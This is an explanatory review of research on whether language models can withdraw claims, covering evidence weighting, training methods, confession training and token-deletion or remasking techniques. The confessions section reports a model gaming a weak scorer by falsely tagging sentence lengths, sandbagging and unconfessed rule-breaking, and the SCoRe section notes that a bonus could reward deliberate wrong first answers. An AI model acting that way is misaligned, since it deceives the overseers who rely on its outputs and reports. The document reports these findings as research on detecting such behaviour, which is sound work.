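Whether new evidence should overturn a conclusion depends partly on how much evidence already supported it. Suppose a coin has landed heads once in two tosses, and another has landed heads 20 times in 40. An observer with no other information should give each a 50% chance of heads next time. If each then lands heads, the estimate should rise to 60% for the first coin but only to about 51% for the second.

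Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the *content* of a belief and the amount of evidence it is worth its *weight*. They measured weight by giving models information about a coin, adding new tosses, and checking how strongly the final estimate followed each. If m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the estimate still follows the old information, and S is how strongly it follows the new tosses, the weight is

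> w = m × a/S.

For example, if old information has four times as much weight in a model's estimate as 16 new tosses, it has the same weight as 64 tosses. An ideal observer should give 64 earlier tosses this weight whether it sees the full sequence or only the total numbers of heads and tails.

Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and six Qwen models, the largest with 397 billion weights. Depending on the model, 64 tosses counted as between 20 and 53 when written out, and as between 9 and 151 when summarised. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. In the three smallest, a summary counted as a few dozen tosses whether it reported 8 or 64.

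In long conversations, a program may replace earlier messages with a summary to save space. The summary can preserve the model's conclusion but change how much evidence the model needs before withdrawing it. Depending on the model, the conclusion might become too easy or too hard to overturn.

Reasoning in writing largely solved the problem. When the models wrote the counts into the context before answering, the 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 tosses in either form. Their answers followed the written count even when it was wrong.

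Li and colleagues also steered some of the models towards a particular estimate, using a method like Yang and Jia's. In two 8-billion-weight models, the steered estimate remained after a neutral passage about a town library but disappeared after 16 new tosses. Steering had produced the estimate without the resistance to new evidence that a corresponding record of tosses would have provided. The effect of steering on retraction in Yang and Jia's experiments might therefore not last once the models receive further evidence.

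### When a premise goes away

So far, the models have had to respond to added information. They may also have to respond when information is withdrawn, as when the library user says she was wrong about it being Tuesday. Her earlier message remains in the context, but the model should no longer rely on it.

Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, tested this with small models. Each model answered a logic question from a set of premises, then saw the premises with one change and answered the question again. In some cases, the change removed a premise that the conclusion needed, so the right answer became "uncertain". Qwen3-4B got none of these cases right, and Phi-4-mini got two thirds right.

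Qwen3-1.7B revised correctly every time Dhanda added a premise that supported the conclusion, but never when he removed the support or added a fact that defeated it. It may be easier for a model to use a sentence that is present than to work out what follows from its absence.

These results come from sets of only 20 or 30 questions, and the models had to choose a label without reasoning first. The results also don't establish why the models failed. A model might still have been relying on the old premise, sticking to its earlier answer, or failing to recognise when nothing follows. Giving the model the shortened list of premises in a new conversation would help separate these explanations, because the old premise and the old answer would both be gone.

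The earlier results from Dokme and Heck and from Guo and colleagues suggest that old text has a lasting influence. GPT-4o almost always registered the removal of a premise in He and colleagues' test, but a model could detect the removal and still be influenced by the premise, so that test doesn't show whether the influence ended.

### What should a retraction score count?

A high retraction rate is not good in itself. Negative steering, for example, made a model retract nearly all of its wrong answers, but also most of its right ones.

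A useful test would therefore pair each case that calls for retraction with a similar one that doesn't, and report both results. Wilie and colleagues did this with the essay and library example. Dhanda reported three separate rates: how often a model keeps an outdated answer, how often it changes an answer after an irrelevant edit, and how often it says "uncertain".

After the edits, Qwen3-0.6B answered "uncertain" to every question. That was the right answer wherever Dhanda had removed the supporting premise, so the model scored perfectly on those questions. Without the other questions, the weakest model in the study would have looked like the best at retraction.

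The tests also disagree about what a model should say once the support for a claim has gone.

| Test | Expected answer | A model that merely suspends judgement is |
|---|---|---|
| Wilie and colleagues, library might close | "May or may not" | Right |
| Dhanda, supporting premise removed | "Uncertain" | Right |
| *DERELAB*, claim defeated | "No" | Wrong |

A clearer test would offer "I no longer claim this" and "this is false" as separate answers. A model could then get credit for withdrawing a claim after an undercutting defeater, and lose credit for denying the claim without evidence that it is false. The test should also restore the support, as the news about the branch did in the library conversation, and check whether the model reinstates the claim. *DERELAB* includes updates that restore a defeated conclusion, but its accuracy figures combine them with other supporting evidence.

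The harm done by each of the two kinds of mistake depends on how a model is used, so we can't set the balance between them with a single number. A model that helps a doctor check for dangerous drug interactions should probably withdraw a claim that two drugs are safe together even when the evidence against it is fairly weak. A model that marks exams should not change a grade just because a student keeps asking.

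## Can retraction be trained?

There are two main ways a developer can try to teach a model which claims to withdraw and which to keep. One is *imitation*, fine-tuning the model on examples of the right behaviour. An example based on the library conversation might go like this: the assistant says that the library is open, the user mentions the public holiday, and the assistant withdraws its claim. Training makes that last message more probable at that point in the conversation.

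The other method is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This works best where a program can check the answers, as with sums, computer code or the marks in an adaptive proof.

Imitation training rewards a model for matching the words in its examples. The model may do this by learning when to withdraw a claim, or just by learning that "I take that back" tends to follow an objection. Yang and Jia's model, fine-tuned on examples, took back many right answers along with the wrong ones.

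Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grading program checks. If the program checks only the final answer to a maths problem, a model that withdraws a wrong answer without finding a better one scores zero, the same as a model that keeps it. To reward retraction itself, the program has to identify which claims should still stand and give credit for leaving a question open.

### Why copying corrections failed

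Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried both methods on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. After the model attempted each maths problem, the researchers told it, whether or not its solution was right, that the solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. The last two columns below give shares of all the problems.

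| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Copying the model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Copying wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

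The successful corrections included no cases where the model should have kept its answer, and after training on them, it changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. When the third method also included pairs in which both answers were right, the model stopped making corrections altogether. Kumar and colleagues call this *behaviour collapse*.

They also found a *distribution shift*. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, but fine-tuning changes which mistakes a model makes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the recorded mistakes but worse at correcting its own.

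Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the shift because the model trains on its own current answers, but it still led to collapse. A model can reach a correct final answer by correcting its first attempt or by getting the first attempt right and leaving it unchanged. Both earn the same reward on the training problems, and the model learned to do the second.

Kumar and colleagues' own method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards the second attempt while keeping the first attempts close to the original model's, so the model has to practise repairing its usual mistakes. The next stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

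> bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number. The bonus is α when the model corrects a wrong answer, −α when it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

On maths, the original model's accuracy fell 11.2 percentage points between its first and second attempts, while the SCoRe model's rose 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. The SCoRe model therefore mainly learned when not to retract, and it still corrected only 14.5% of its wrong first answers.

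The gain carried over to new problems of the same kind. The researchers trained a second model on one collection of short programming tasks and tested it on another. Its second attempts scored 12.2 points higher than its first, compared with 3.0 points before training, and here most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers. In every test, however, the researchers told the model to look for a mistake, so the results don't show whether it would reconsider an answer without being asked.

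The bonus could also encourage a model to answer wrongly at first so that it can correct itself. Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1, so a wrong answer followed by a correct one receives a reward of 1 + α, which is more than the 2 for being right both times. First attempts improved during training, so the model doesn't seem to have learned to do this. But a developer who rewards retractions has to make sure that a model can't increase its reward by making false claims in order to withdraw them.

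### Copying a teacher that is sometimes wrong

Imitation worked better when the teacher was a program that updates its estimates by Bayes' rule, which the previous section used in the calculation about the 70%-accurate adviser. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to a simulated user over five rounds. In each round the model picked one of three flights, then saw which one the user preferred. It had to infer from the user's choices how much the user cared about price, duration, stops and departure time.

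The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on the recommendations of an *oracle*, which knew the user's preferences and was always right. They fine-tuned another on the recommendations of the Bayesian program, which knew only what the user had chosen so far and was often wrong in the early rounds. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, with accuracy after the final round for hotels and shopping:

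| | Flights, after round 1 | Flights, after round 5 | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37% | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Taught by the oracle | 50% | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Taught by the Bayesian program | 57% | 76% | 66% | 73% |

The Bayesian program itself reached 81% on flights. Training on its guesses worked better than training on the right answers, probably because each guess was the best one given the evidence so far. An oracle's early answers depend on knowledge that the model doesn't have, and they are right from the start, so they never improve.

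The distribution shift that undermined imitation in the maths experiment matters less here. The user's choices don't depend on the model's recommendations, so the fine-tuned model receives much the same evidence as its teacher did. When a model learns to correct its own maths, however, training keeps changing the mistakes it has to correct.

The gain carried over to hotels and shopping without further training, although models fine-tuned directly on shopping did better. The gain was less clear with 500 human participants as users. The models taught by the Bayesian program improved from round to round and beat those taught by the oracle, but they beat the original models only in some model families. Most people like cheap flights, so the original models could guess well without learning anything about the individual.

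In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used probes to read estimates of the user's preferences from inside the same fine-tuned models, then used each estimate to calculate the best flight exactly. This raised agreement with the Bayesian program only from 84% to 86% for the model taught by that program, but from 69% to 78% for the model taught by the oracle. The oracle-taught model had therefore learned information that its recommendations did not reflect.

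They then replaced the internal estimate with a different one and checked whether each recommendation changed when, and only when, it should. The Bayesian-taught model scored 77%, and the oracle-taught model scored 52%, which is close to chance. Many of the models in earlier sections registered a conflict but did not change their output. The choice of training examples seems to have strengthened the connection between what a model registers and what it does, at least on this task.

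But none of these models retracted a statement. Each round offered new flights, so a model could change its estimate without mentioning its earlier recommendations.

### Twelve tasks about arguments

Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (*ArgGYM*, 2026) trained a model on problems much closer to adaptive proofs. Their program generates puzzles in ASPIC+, the framework in which arguments can rebut and undercut one another. Each puzzle has premises, strict and defeasible rules, and preferences between them, and is nearly always written in symbols instead of ordinary language.

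A logic engine computes which claims survive and scores the model's answer. In some tasks, the model must change the puzzle so that a claim does or doesn't survive. The engine then applies the change and recalculates, so the model's answer doesn't have to match a stored one. A separately written engine gave the same results in all 11,400 evaluations the researchers compared.

The table shows the share of problems in each of the twelve tasks that Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, got completely right before and after training.

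| Task | What the model has to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalisation | Turn a description in English into premises and rules | 7.5% | 23.1% |
| Claim chain | List the steps that support an accepted claim, in order | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Defeat diagnosis | Find where the support for a claim fails, and why | 15.8% | 24.4% |
| Status query | Give the status of each listed claim | 13.3% | 33.9% |
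| Semantics query | Say which claims hold under a stated standard of acceptance | 12.5% | 17.8% |
| Perturbation | List every claim whose status changes after an update, with its new status | 1.7% | 13.1% |
| Preference construction | Add preferences that give claims the requested statuses | 40.0% | 45.8% |
| Counterargument | Get the opposite claim accepted without adding strict rules | 20.0% | 83.6% |
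| Counterargument, strict rules allowed | The same, with strict rules available | 24.2% | 79.2% |
| Attack | Get an accepted claim overruled | 15.0% | 89.7% |
| Defence | Get an attacked claim accepted | 21.7% | 89.4% |
| Attack and defence | Get one claim overruled and another accepted | 25.8% | 92.5% |

Deveci and colleagues first tested 18 models on a fixed set of 1,440 problems at fifteen levels of complexity. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, getting 82.4% of the problems completely right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 62.9%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 45.0%, and the smallest model solved none. The researchers did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

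Models often got most of an answer right but not all of it. With partial credit, Qwen3.5-27B scored 88.7 out of 100 on status queries, but only 35.8% of its answers were completely right. These near misses matter for retraction because someone may act on a claim the model overlooked.

Gemini 3.8 Flash got about 87% of the perturbation problems completely right, so a current model can usually work out what an update defeats when given the rules. Its weak point was comparing the strength of arguments. It diagnosed every defeat correctly when strength depended on an argument's last defeasible rule, but only 15% of them when it depended on the argument's weakest part.

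In the training experiment, the researchers had Qwen3.5-4B write 16 answers to each newly generated problem, then trained it to make the better answers in each group more likely. A fully correct answer scored 1, and a partly correct answer could score up to 0.3 on four of the analysis tasks, including perturbation and status query.

After 200 training rounds of 18 problems each, overall success on unseen problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. On the three most complex levels, which were not used in training, it rose from 6.2% to 38.4%. The model had therefore learned something it could apply to more complex problems than those it had practised on.

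But most of the improvement was in building arguments. Success rose from 24.4% to 80.0% on the six constructive tasks, and from 16.4% to 26.6% on the six analysis tasks. Perturbation is the closest of the twelve tasks to retraction. In the library example, the model would have to list the claim that the library is open and the claim about returning the book, but leave out the due date. After training, it still failed 87% of perturbation problems.

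One likely reason is that an attack needs only one successful move, whereas a complete retraction has to include every claim that no longer holds and no others. A model could become very good at defeating claims while remaining poor at working out which other claims must then be withdrawn.

Reinforcement learning also needs some initial successes to learn from. Half of the preference-construction problems required a preference between premises. The model earned a reward in only 1 of 2,480 training attempts at these problems, and it solved none of them in the tests before or after training.

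### Working out a retraction and making one

Deveci and colleagues then gave the trained model thirteen tests that other researchers had written. It improved slightly, by 1.1 points on BoardgameQA and 1.4 on LogicNMR, two tests that state their rules and exceptions explicitly in ordinary language. It also gained 2.0 points on a test of whether new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion, partly because it more often gave an answer the scoring program could read.

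On Belief-R, Wilie and colleagues' test with the essay and the library, the model withdrew its conclusion in 2.4% of the cases where it should have before training, and in 1.6% after. Both before and after training, it kept its conclusion in over 97% of the cases where keeping it was correct. The model almost always kept its first answer, and training did not usefully change that.

This fits a distinction between working out a retraction and making one. In an ArgGYM problem, the model has to work out how an update affects a set of claims that aren't its own, so the task itself calls for rechecking them. In conversation, the model must first detect that a remark affects something it said earlier, and then state what has changed.

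Belief-R doesn't isolate that last step, though, because keeping the conclusion is reasonable if the premises are read strictly. On LogicNMR, where the rules explicitly allow exceptions, the same model correctly answered "unknown" in 97.8% of the relevant cases even before training, so it didn't generally avoid answering that nothing follows. It more probably kept its conclusions on Belief-R because it didn't treat the new premise as a defeater.

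To separate these possibilities, a researcher could give the trained model the library conversation in three forms: as labelled rules, as ordinary talk followed by a question about which claims the holiday affects, and as ordinary talk with no question. A model that fails only the third form can work out which claims to retract when asked, but doesn't retract them unprompted.

The training may also have done some harm. On the 440 yes/no questions about non-monotonic reasoning in a test called LogicBench, accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points, or about nine questions. The largest drops were 6.7 points on one type of reasoning about exceptions and 6.3 points on reasoning about priorities, both of which ArgGYM is meant to train.

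The researchers trained one small model once, so the drop of nine questions might not happen again if they repeated the training. They tested the model three times, and it scored between 52.2% and 54.0% on unseen problems, but this range reflects variation in one trained model's answers, not variation between training runs. A larger model might carry more over to ordinary language. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with imitation, so we can't tell which method is better for this purpose.

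It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't teach the kind of revision Belief-R calls for, because none of the rewards were for that. A model that revises 2.4% of the time does produce some revisions to reward. If those were spread evenly over the problems, about a third of groups of 16 answers would contain at least one. A developer would also have to reward the model for keeping conclusions that still stand, or it might learn to abandon every conclusion.

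### Admitting faults after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train admissions separately from answers. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, OpenAI prompted it for a *confession*, a report listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it had followed each one, and any uncertainties. A second model scored the confession only for honesty. This score did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model could admit to cheating without penalty.

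This avoids the risk in SCoRe's bonus. The model gains nothing by making a mistake in order to confess it, since an honest report that all went well also earns the reward. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty should usually be the easiest way to earn the reward. Writing a good program may be hard, but a model that rigged the tests instead can point to where it did so, and the scoring model can easily check.

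In one experiment, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the model scoring it was bad at counting. The first model learned to fool the scorer by putting "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. The same weak judge scored its confessions, yet during training it came to admit nearly every failure in them.

The training also carried over to tests unlike the training tasks. On average across tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Because that figure includes cases in which the model behaved well, the share of failures it left unreported depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

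Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, improved round of training. On most tests, the model became more likely to state plainly that it had failed. On a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, it seemed to get worse, mostly because it admitted giving wrong answers but not the reason. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong, because it already seldom confessed in those cases.

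Almost all the missed confessions came from cases where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Confession training therefore helps least with the failure Yang and Jia found, where the model treats its wrong answer as correct.

A confession also differs from a retraction, because the model admits fault but leaves the false statement in its answer. Caponetto pointed out that people can do the reverse and retract a claim without admitting fault. The confession comes only when someone asks for it, and it may go to a developer instead of the user. But the experiment does show that reinforcement learning can make a model much more likely to report failures it has detected.

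### Could retraction be part of a model's character?

A person who readily admits mistakes usually does so both at work and at home. If developers could train a similar disposition in a model, they wouldn't need examples of every situation in which it might have to withdraw a claim.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish standards for their models. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behavior. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) recommends limiting the harm from a model's mistakes by trying to avoid factual and reasoning errors, expressing uncertainty, and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. If a model has said that a library is open and new evidence shows that it is closed, a user about to go there needs to know that the earlier claim no longer stands. Expressing uncertainty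 isn't enough, because "I may be wrong about the opening hours" doesn't withdraw the claim.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the values, including honesty, that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It mostly favours judgement over fixed rules. Anthropic acknowledges that rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but says a model may apply them badly in situations that nobody foresaw. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* quotes the constitution's example of a possible side effect, in which a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help might teach Claude that it cares more about "bureaucratic box-ticking" than about helping people.

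The same could happen with a rule about retraction. A model that must withdraw any claim when a user cites a source against it would be easy to test, but it would also give in to the invented citations in SycEval. It might learn more generally that it is the kind of assistant that gives in. It would be better to train a concern for accuracy, which gives a model reason both to drop a defeated claim and to keep a sound one.

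According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the constitution's principles during training to criticise and revise its own responses. This gives the model practice in finding faults. But if later training uses only the revised responses, it teaches the model to write better first answers rather than to take back bad ones in front of a user. Tsui blamed similarly polished examples for models' failure to correct themselves.

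A disposition trained in one kind of situation may or may not carry over to others. After training on flights, Qiu and colleagues' models applied what they had learned to hotels and shopping. But ArgGYM training, which more than tripled success at building arguments, didn't make Qwen3.5-4B any more likely to revise its conclusions on Belief-R.

Neither experiment tried to give a model a general concern for accuracy, so both bear on the question only indirectly. Still, they suggest that when the training examples resemble a retraction test, a better score on that test is weak evidence of a disposition to retract.

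Making a model more willing to back down could solve only part of the problem. Guo and colleagues' models often noted a conflict and kept their answer anyway. Greater willingness might change that, but it would not help a model that has not noticed the conflict. One way to test how much willingness helps would be to train a model to advise other people on whether to withdraw their claims, then see whether it withdraws its own without being asked, and whether it keeps them when a user objects without giving a reason.

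## Can a model be made to delete or rewrite what it has already generated?

Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to write "I take that back", but a standard model still can't remove the retracted claim, because its context, like a proof, only grows. Several groups have changed the inference procedure so that a model can delete or rewrite its own text.

### A backspace key

The simplest change is to give the model a symbol that deletes the previous token. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) does this to stop small errors from building up. A model with a 1% chance of choosing a bad token at each step has only a 37% chance of writing 100 tokens without one. After a bad token, the text looks less like the training data, so the model's next choices tend to be worse.

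Cundy and Ermon's method lets the model output a backspace instead of a word at any step. The program then removes the last token and the stored calculations for it, and the model continues as if it had never written that token. To train the model, they inserted random wrong tokens into ordinary text, each followed by a backspace. They also used a training objective that penalises the model when its writing drifts from human text.

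They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and scored it on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, with a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.91 with the new objective and 0.85 with ordinary training. Adding the backspace examples to ordinary training gave 0.84, so the backspace symbol didn't help without the new objective.

The researchers also gave a model addition problems whose answers already began with wrong digits. For 4354 + 33 in base 8, the answer began with 5. The model deleted the 5 but then wrote 4417 instead of the correct answer, 4407.

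In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) measured which mistakes a model catches when it can delete its own text. Diab's small models write with a cursor, and at each step they insert a token, move the cursor, delete the token to its left, or stop. Some training examples insert a wrong token copied from nearby text, then immediately delete and replace it. After training, Diab inserted tokens as if a model had just written them and recorded how likely it was to delete each kind.

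| Planted token | Probability that the model deletes it next |
|---|---|
| A repeat of the token before it | 85–87% |
| Another token from nearby text | 51–53% |
| A random token | 14–19% |
| A plausible but wrong token | 5% |
| The correct token | 4% |

The models had mainly learned to catch the kind of mistake in their training examples. When Diab planted random words in the examples instead of nearby ones, a model deleted 43% of random tokens but only 15% of repeated ones. Models that had seen no such examples never deleted anything.

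Larger models might do better, as these had at most 300 million weights. But plausible mistakes matter most for retraction. For example, "The library is open" is a natural sentence even on a public holiday, when the library is closed.

### Starting the answer again

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, gave models a reset symbol. A model that has begun an unsafe answer can write the symbol and start again. A program then removes everything before the symbol, so the user sees only the new answer.

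In the first stage of training, the model imitates examples in which an unsafe beginning is followed by a reset and a safe answer. In the second, it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses to reset after an unsafe start and continue after a safe one. On prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, Llama 3 8B reset only 0.2% of the time after the first stage, but 49.9% after the second. After both stages, it gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model that had the same training without resets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the resets discarded safe text.

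A full reset is wasteful if only one sentence in a long answer is faulty. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes a model that can go back to any point and replace the faulty passage. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model first names the type of violation and then writes a symbol that specifies how far to go back. Unlike a backspace, this method at least gives a reason for the deletion.

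### Erasing finished reasoning

*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) deletes text for a different reason, to save space. The model writes one marker where a piece of working begins, another where the working ends and its result begins, and a third after the result. When the third marker appears, a program deletes the working and all three markers but keeps the result. One piece of working can contain others, so the program can delete the working for a smaller step before the model finishes the larger one.

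To make training examples, the researchers ran programs that solve puzzles by systematic search and recorded every step, with the markers in place. One test was Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses clues about five houses to work out who owns the fish. A model with 25 million weights and room for 2,048 tokens solved 97% of these puzzles. Without erasure, the same model solved 25%, which is close to guessing. Erasure reduced the longest text that the method needs to hold at once from about 151,000 tokens to 3,335.

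PENCIL mostly deletes intermediate steps because they are no longer needed, not because anything has defeated them. During a search, the model does abandon guesses that lead to contradictions, as de Kleer's puzzle program did. But once it reaches a result, it deletes the reasons for that result, and retraction depends on those reasons. If a model keeps "the library is open" and erases "because it is Tuesday", it may not be able to tell whether news of a public holiday affects the claim.

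A developer could train the model to include its presumptions in each result. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) combines PENCIL's erasure with a memory outside the context, and that memory could also hold the presumptions.

### Filling in blanks and emptying them again

*Text diffusion models* start with a row of blanks and fill in several at each step, in any order rather than from left to right, using the words on both sides of each blank. Developers train them to predict words hidden at random in real text.

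In the standard version, a word stays fixed once the model has filled it in. This causes trouble when the model fills in several blanks at once. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, give the example of a sentence that could begin "They sell" or "She sells". If the model chooses the two words independently, it can produce "She sell".

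Their method, ReMDM, gives each filled position a small chance of becoming blank again, so the model can refill it with more of the text in view. In the version for long runs, the model first writes most of the text as usual. It then repeatedly blanks and refills some words, and finally fills in whatever is left.

ReMDM works on existing diffusion models without retraining. With 4,096 steps, it raised one model's MAUVE score from 0.035 to 0.656, while a left-to-right model of the same design scored 0.760. Gains were much smaller on tasks with correct answers. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA improved from 45.2% to 46.1% on a number puzzle.

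The method can be more likely to blank words that had a low probability when the model chose them. But the high MAUVE score came from a version that chose which words to blank at random. Blanking a good word does little harm if the model usually puts back the same word or another good one.

*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lets a model overwrite words directly. If the model later gives a different word a high enough probability at some position, that word replaces the old one. The model can also return to earlier blocks of text after writing later ones. Its training includes repairing text that contains random errors.

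Across 33 benchmarks, the version with 100 billion weights averaged 73.5 in its careful mode, compared with 72.4 for its predecessor. In its fast mode it averaged 72.3 but wrote 5.9 tokens per step instead of 3.1. So the ability to edit mostly made the model faster, because it could write a rough draft and repair it. The new model was also trained with reinforcement learning, which may account for some of the difference.

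Random errors differ from the errors a model makes itself, so Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a smaller LLaDA2.1 model on mistakes from its own drafts. The model generally became more accurate while making fewer edits. Kumar and colleagues had already found a mismatch between training errors and a model's own errors when they trained models to correct recorded mistakes in maths.

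*Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026), a second paper by the same researcher, separates finding a suspicious word from deciding what to do about it. When the words were found by the same method, blanking them and filling them in later worked better than replacing them at once. Blanking a word resembles a retraction, since it leaves the question open for a while, whereas replacing it at once resembles a correction.

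However, *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from three methods that blank words according to the model's confidence. At the usual setting, where the model works on 32 tokens at a time, none was meaningfully better than a well-tuned method without blanking. When the researchers looked closely at one of the three, the model usually put the same word back. They suggest that effective blanking may require changes to training.

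### Does rewriting let a model compute more?

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On Powerful Ways to Generate*, mathematically compared left-to-right models, ordinary diffusion models, and diffusion models that can also blank, insert and delete tokens.

Letting a model write tokens in any order adds little by itself, because a left-to-right model of similar size can imitate it by stating where each token goes, provided both write one token per step. Rewriting makes a much larger difference because the model can reuse positions, so its context only has to be as large as the memory the problem needs. A model that can't rewrite uses each position only once, and with a context of S positions it can't solve problems that take more than roughly S³ steps.

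Suppose a puzzle has fifty yes-or-no choices, and the only way to solve it is to try the combinations, about a quadrillion of them, one by one. Someone with a pencil and an eraser can do this on one sheet of paper, but someone who can't erase needs new paper for every attempt, though the eraser doesn't save any time.

If the context can grow only polynomially with the size of the problem, a model that cannot rewrite what it has generated can solve only problems in P, the class that a computer can solve in polynomial time. With rewriting, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time.

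The result rests on several assumptions:

- The model has a fixed number of layers, and its internal vectors grow slowly with the length of the problem.
- It can take as many steps as it needs, even exponentially many.
- It has suitable weights, which training may not find.
- PSPACE really is larger than P, as most researchers believe.

*PENCIL* proves a similar result for left-to-right models, so the advantage of erasing doesn't depend on diffusion. But *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) proves a limit on diffusion models that holds even when they can blank and revise earlier tokens.

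Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on 100 Sudoku puzzles. It could blank squares after a failed attempt, and it solved 99.3% of new puzzles. The best left-to-right and ordinary diffusion models in their comparison reached 87.2% and 89.5% after training on 1.8 million puzzles.

Retracting a claim in a conversation doesn't require this extra power, because marking the record takes few comparisons. Rewriting could be more useful for checking in advance whether a conclusion will survive all further reasoning, which can require a very long search.

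They also prove that, under certain assumptions about computational difficulty, a left-to-right model with a fixed number of layers cannot always work out the current text from a log of edits, but can if it writes out the current state from time to time. Keeping everything may therefore make the current text harder to recover. Marks on a proof are easier to follow than edits because the lines don't move, but a model might still cope better with a long conversation if it occasionally restated which claims still stood.

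### What decides when to delete?

| Method | Operation | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Ermon | Delete the last token | Text unlike the training data |
| Diab | Delete the token beside the cursor | Mostly errors like those in the training examples |
| Zhang and colleagues | Discard the answer so far | An answer that seems unsafe |
| Yang and colleagues (*PENCIL*) | Erase working, keep the result | The end of a piece of working |
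| Wang and colleagues | Blank a word | Chance, or low probability when written |
| Bie and colleagues | Overwrite a word | High probability of a different word |

Only the puzzle solvers clearly react to defeaters, since they abandon a guess when it leads to a contradiction. A model that emits the reset symbol also retracts its answer for a reason, but the reason is that the answer breaks a rule, not that it is false. None of these experiments had a user present new evidence against an earlier claim.

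Evidence that defeats a claim can also make its words less probable. If a diffusion model writes that the library is open and later writes that today is a public holiday, "open" may become less probable and the program may blank it. Some methods train a detector for such conflicts. *NAVIRA* (2026) describes one that estimates whether each word is correct given the words around it, and *BackPlay* (2026) uses later text to find earlier mistakes.

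But a claim can still sound likely after it has been defeated, and some well-founded claims are surprising, such as that this branch opens on public holidays. The model also has to fill the blank. If it writes "open" again, nothing has changed, and if it writes "closed", it has denied the claim without evidence. To suspend judgement, it would have to rewrite more of the sentence.

All of these methods combine a built-in operation with something learned. The program performs the deletion, but the timing depends on training. Diab's models had a delete action from the start but never used it until they were given examples. Even ReMDM, which needs no retraining and can delete words at random, relies on the model's existing training to replace them with better ones.

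### Deleting a claim or taking it back

Suppose the assistant writes that the library is open and deletes the sentence before the user sees it. It has only revised a draft, because it never put the claim forward. Most of the methods above also change text before the user sees it.

Deleting the sentence doesn't help the user if she has already read it and set off for the library. She is in the same position as Albert's colleagues when Shannon stopped standing by her statement and told nobody. If she looks back at the conversation, she won't find the claim she relied on. As with Trump's tweet in Caponetto's example, the deletion doesn't count as a retraction.

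Deletion also makes a claim harder to reinstate. A marked line in an adaptive proof can be unmarked when the reason for doubting it no longer holds, but a model has to generate a deleted claim again, and may have lost the reasoning that led to it.

Removing old text made the models in Guo and colleagues' experiment more likely to abandon wrong answers. That is a reason to remove a defeated claim from the context the model reads, but not from the record the user sees.

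The reset symbol, by contrast, hides the discarded text from the user but leaves it in the model's context while the model writes the new answer. Diab's models also receive a log of all their actions, including the words they deleted. For retraction, it would be better to remove the defeated claim from the model's context, keep the evidence against it so that the model doesn't make the claim again, and show the user both the claim and the reason for withdrawing it.

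## Can a logic engine do the retracting for a language model?

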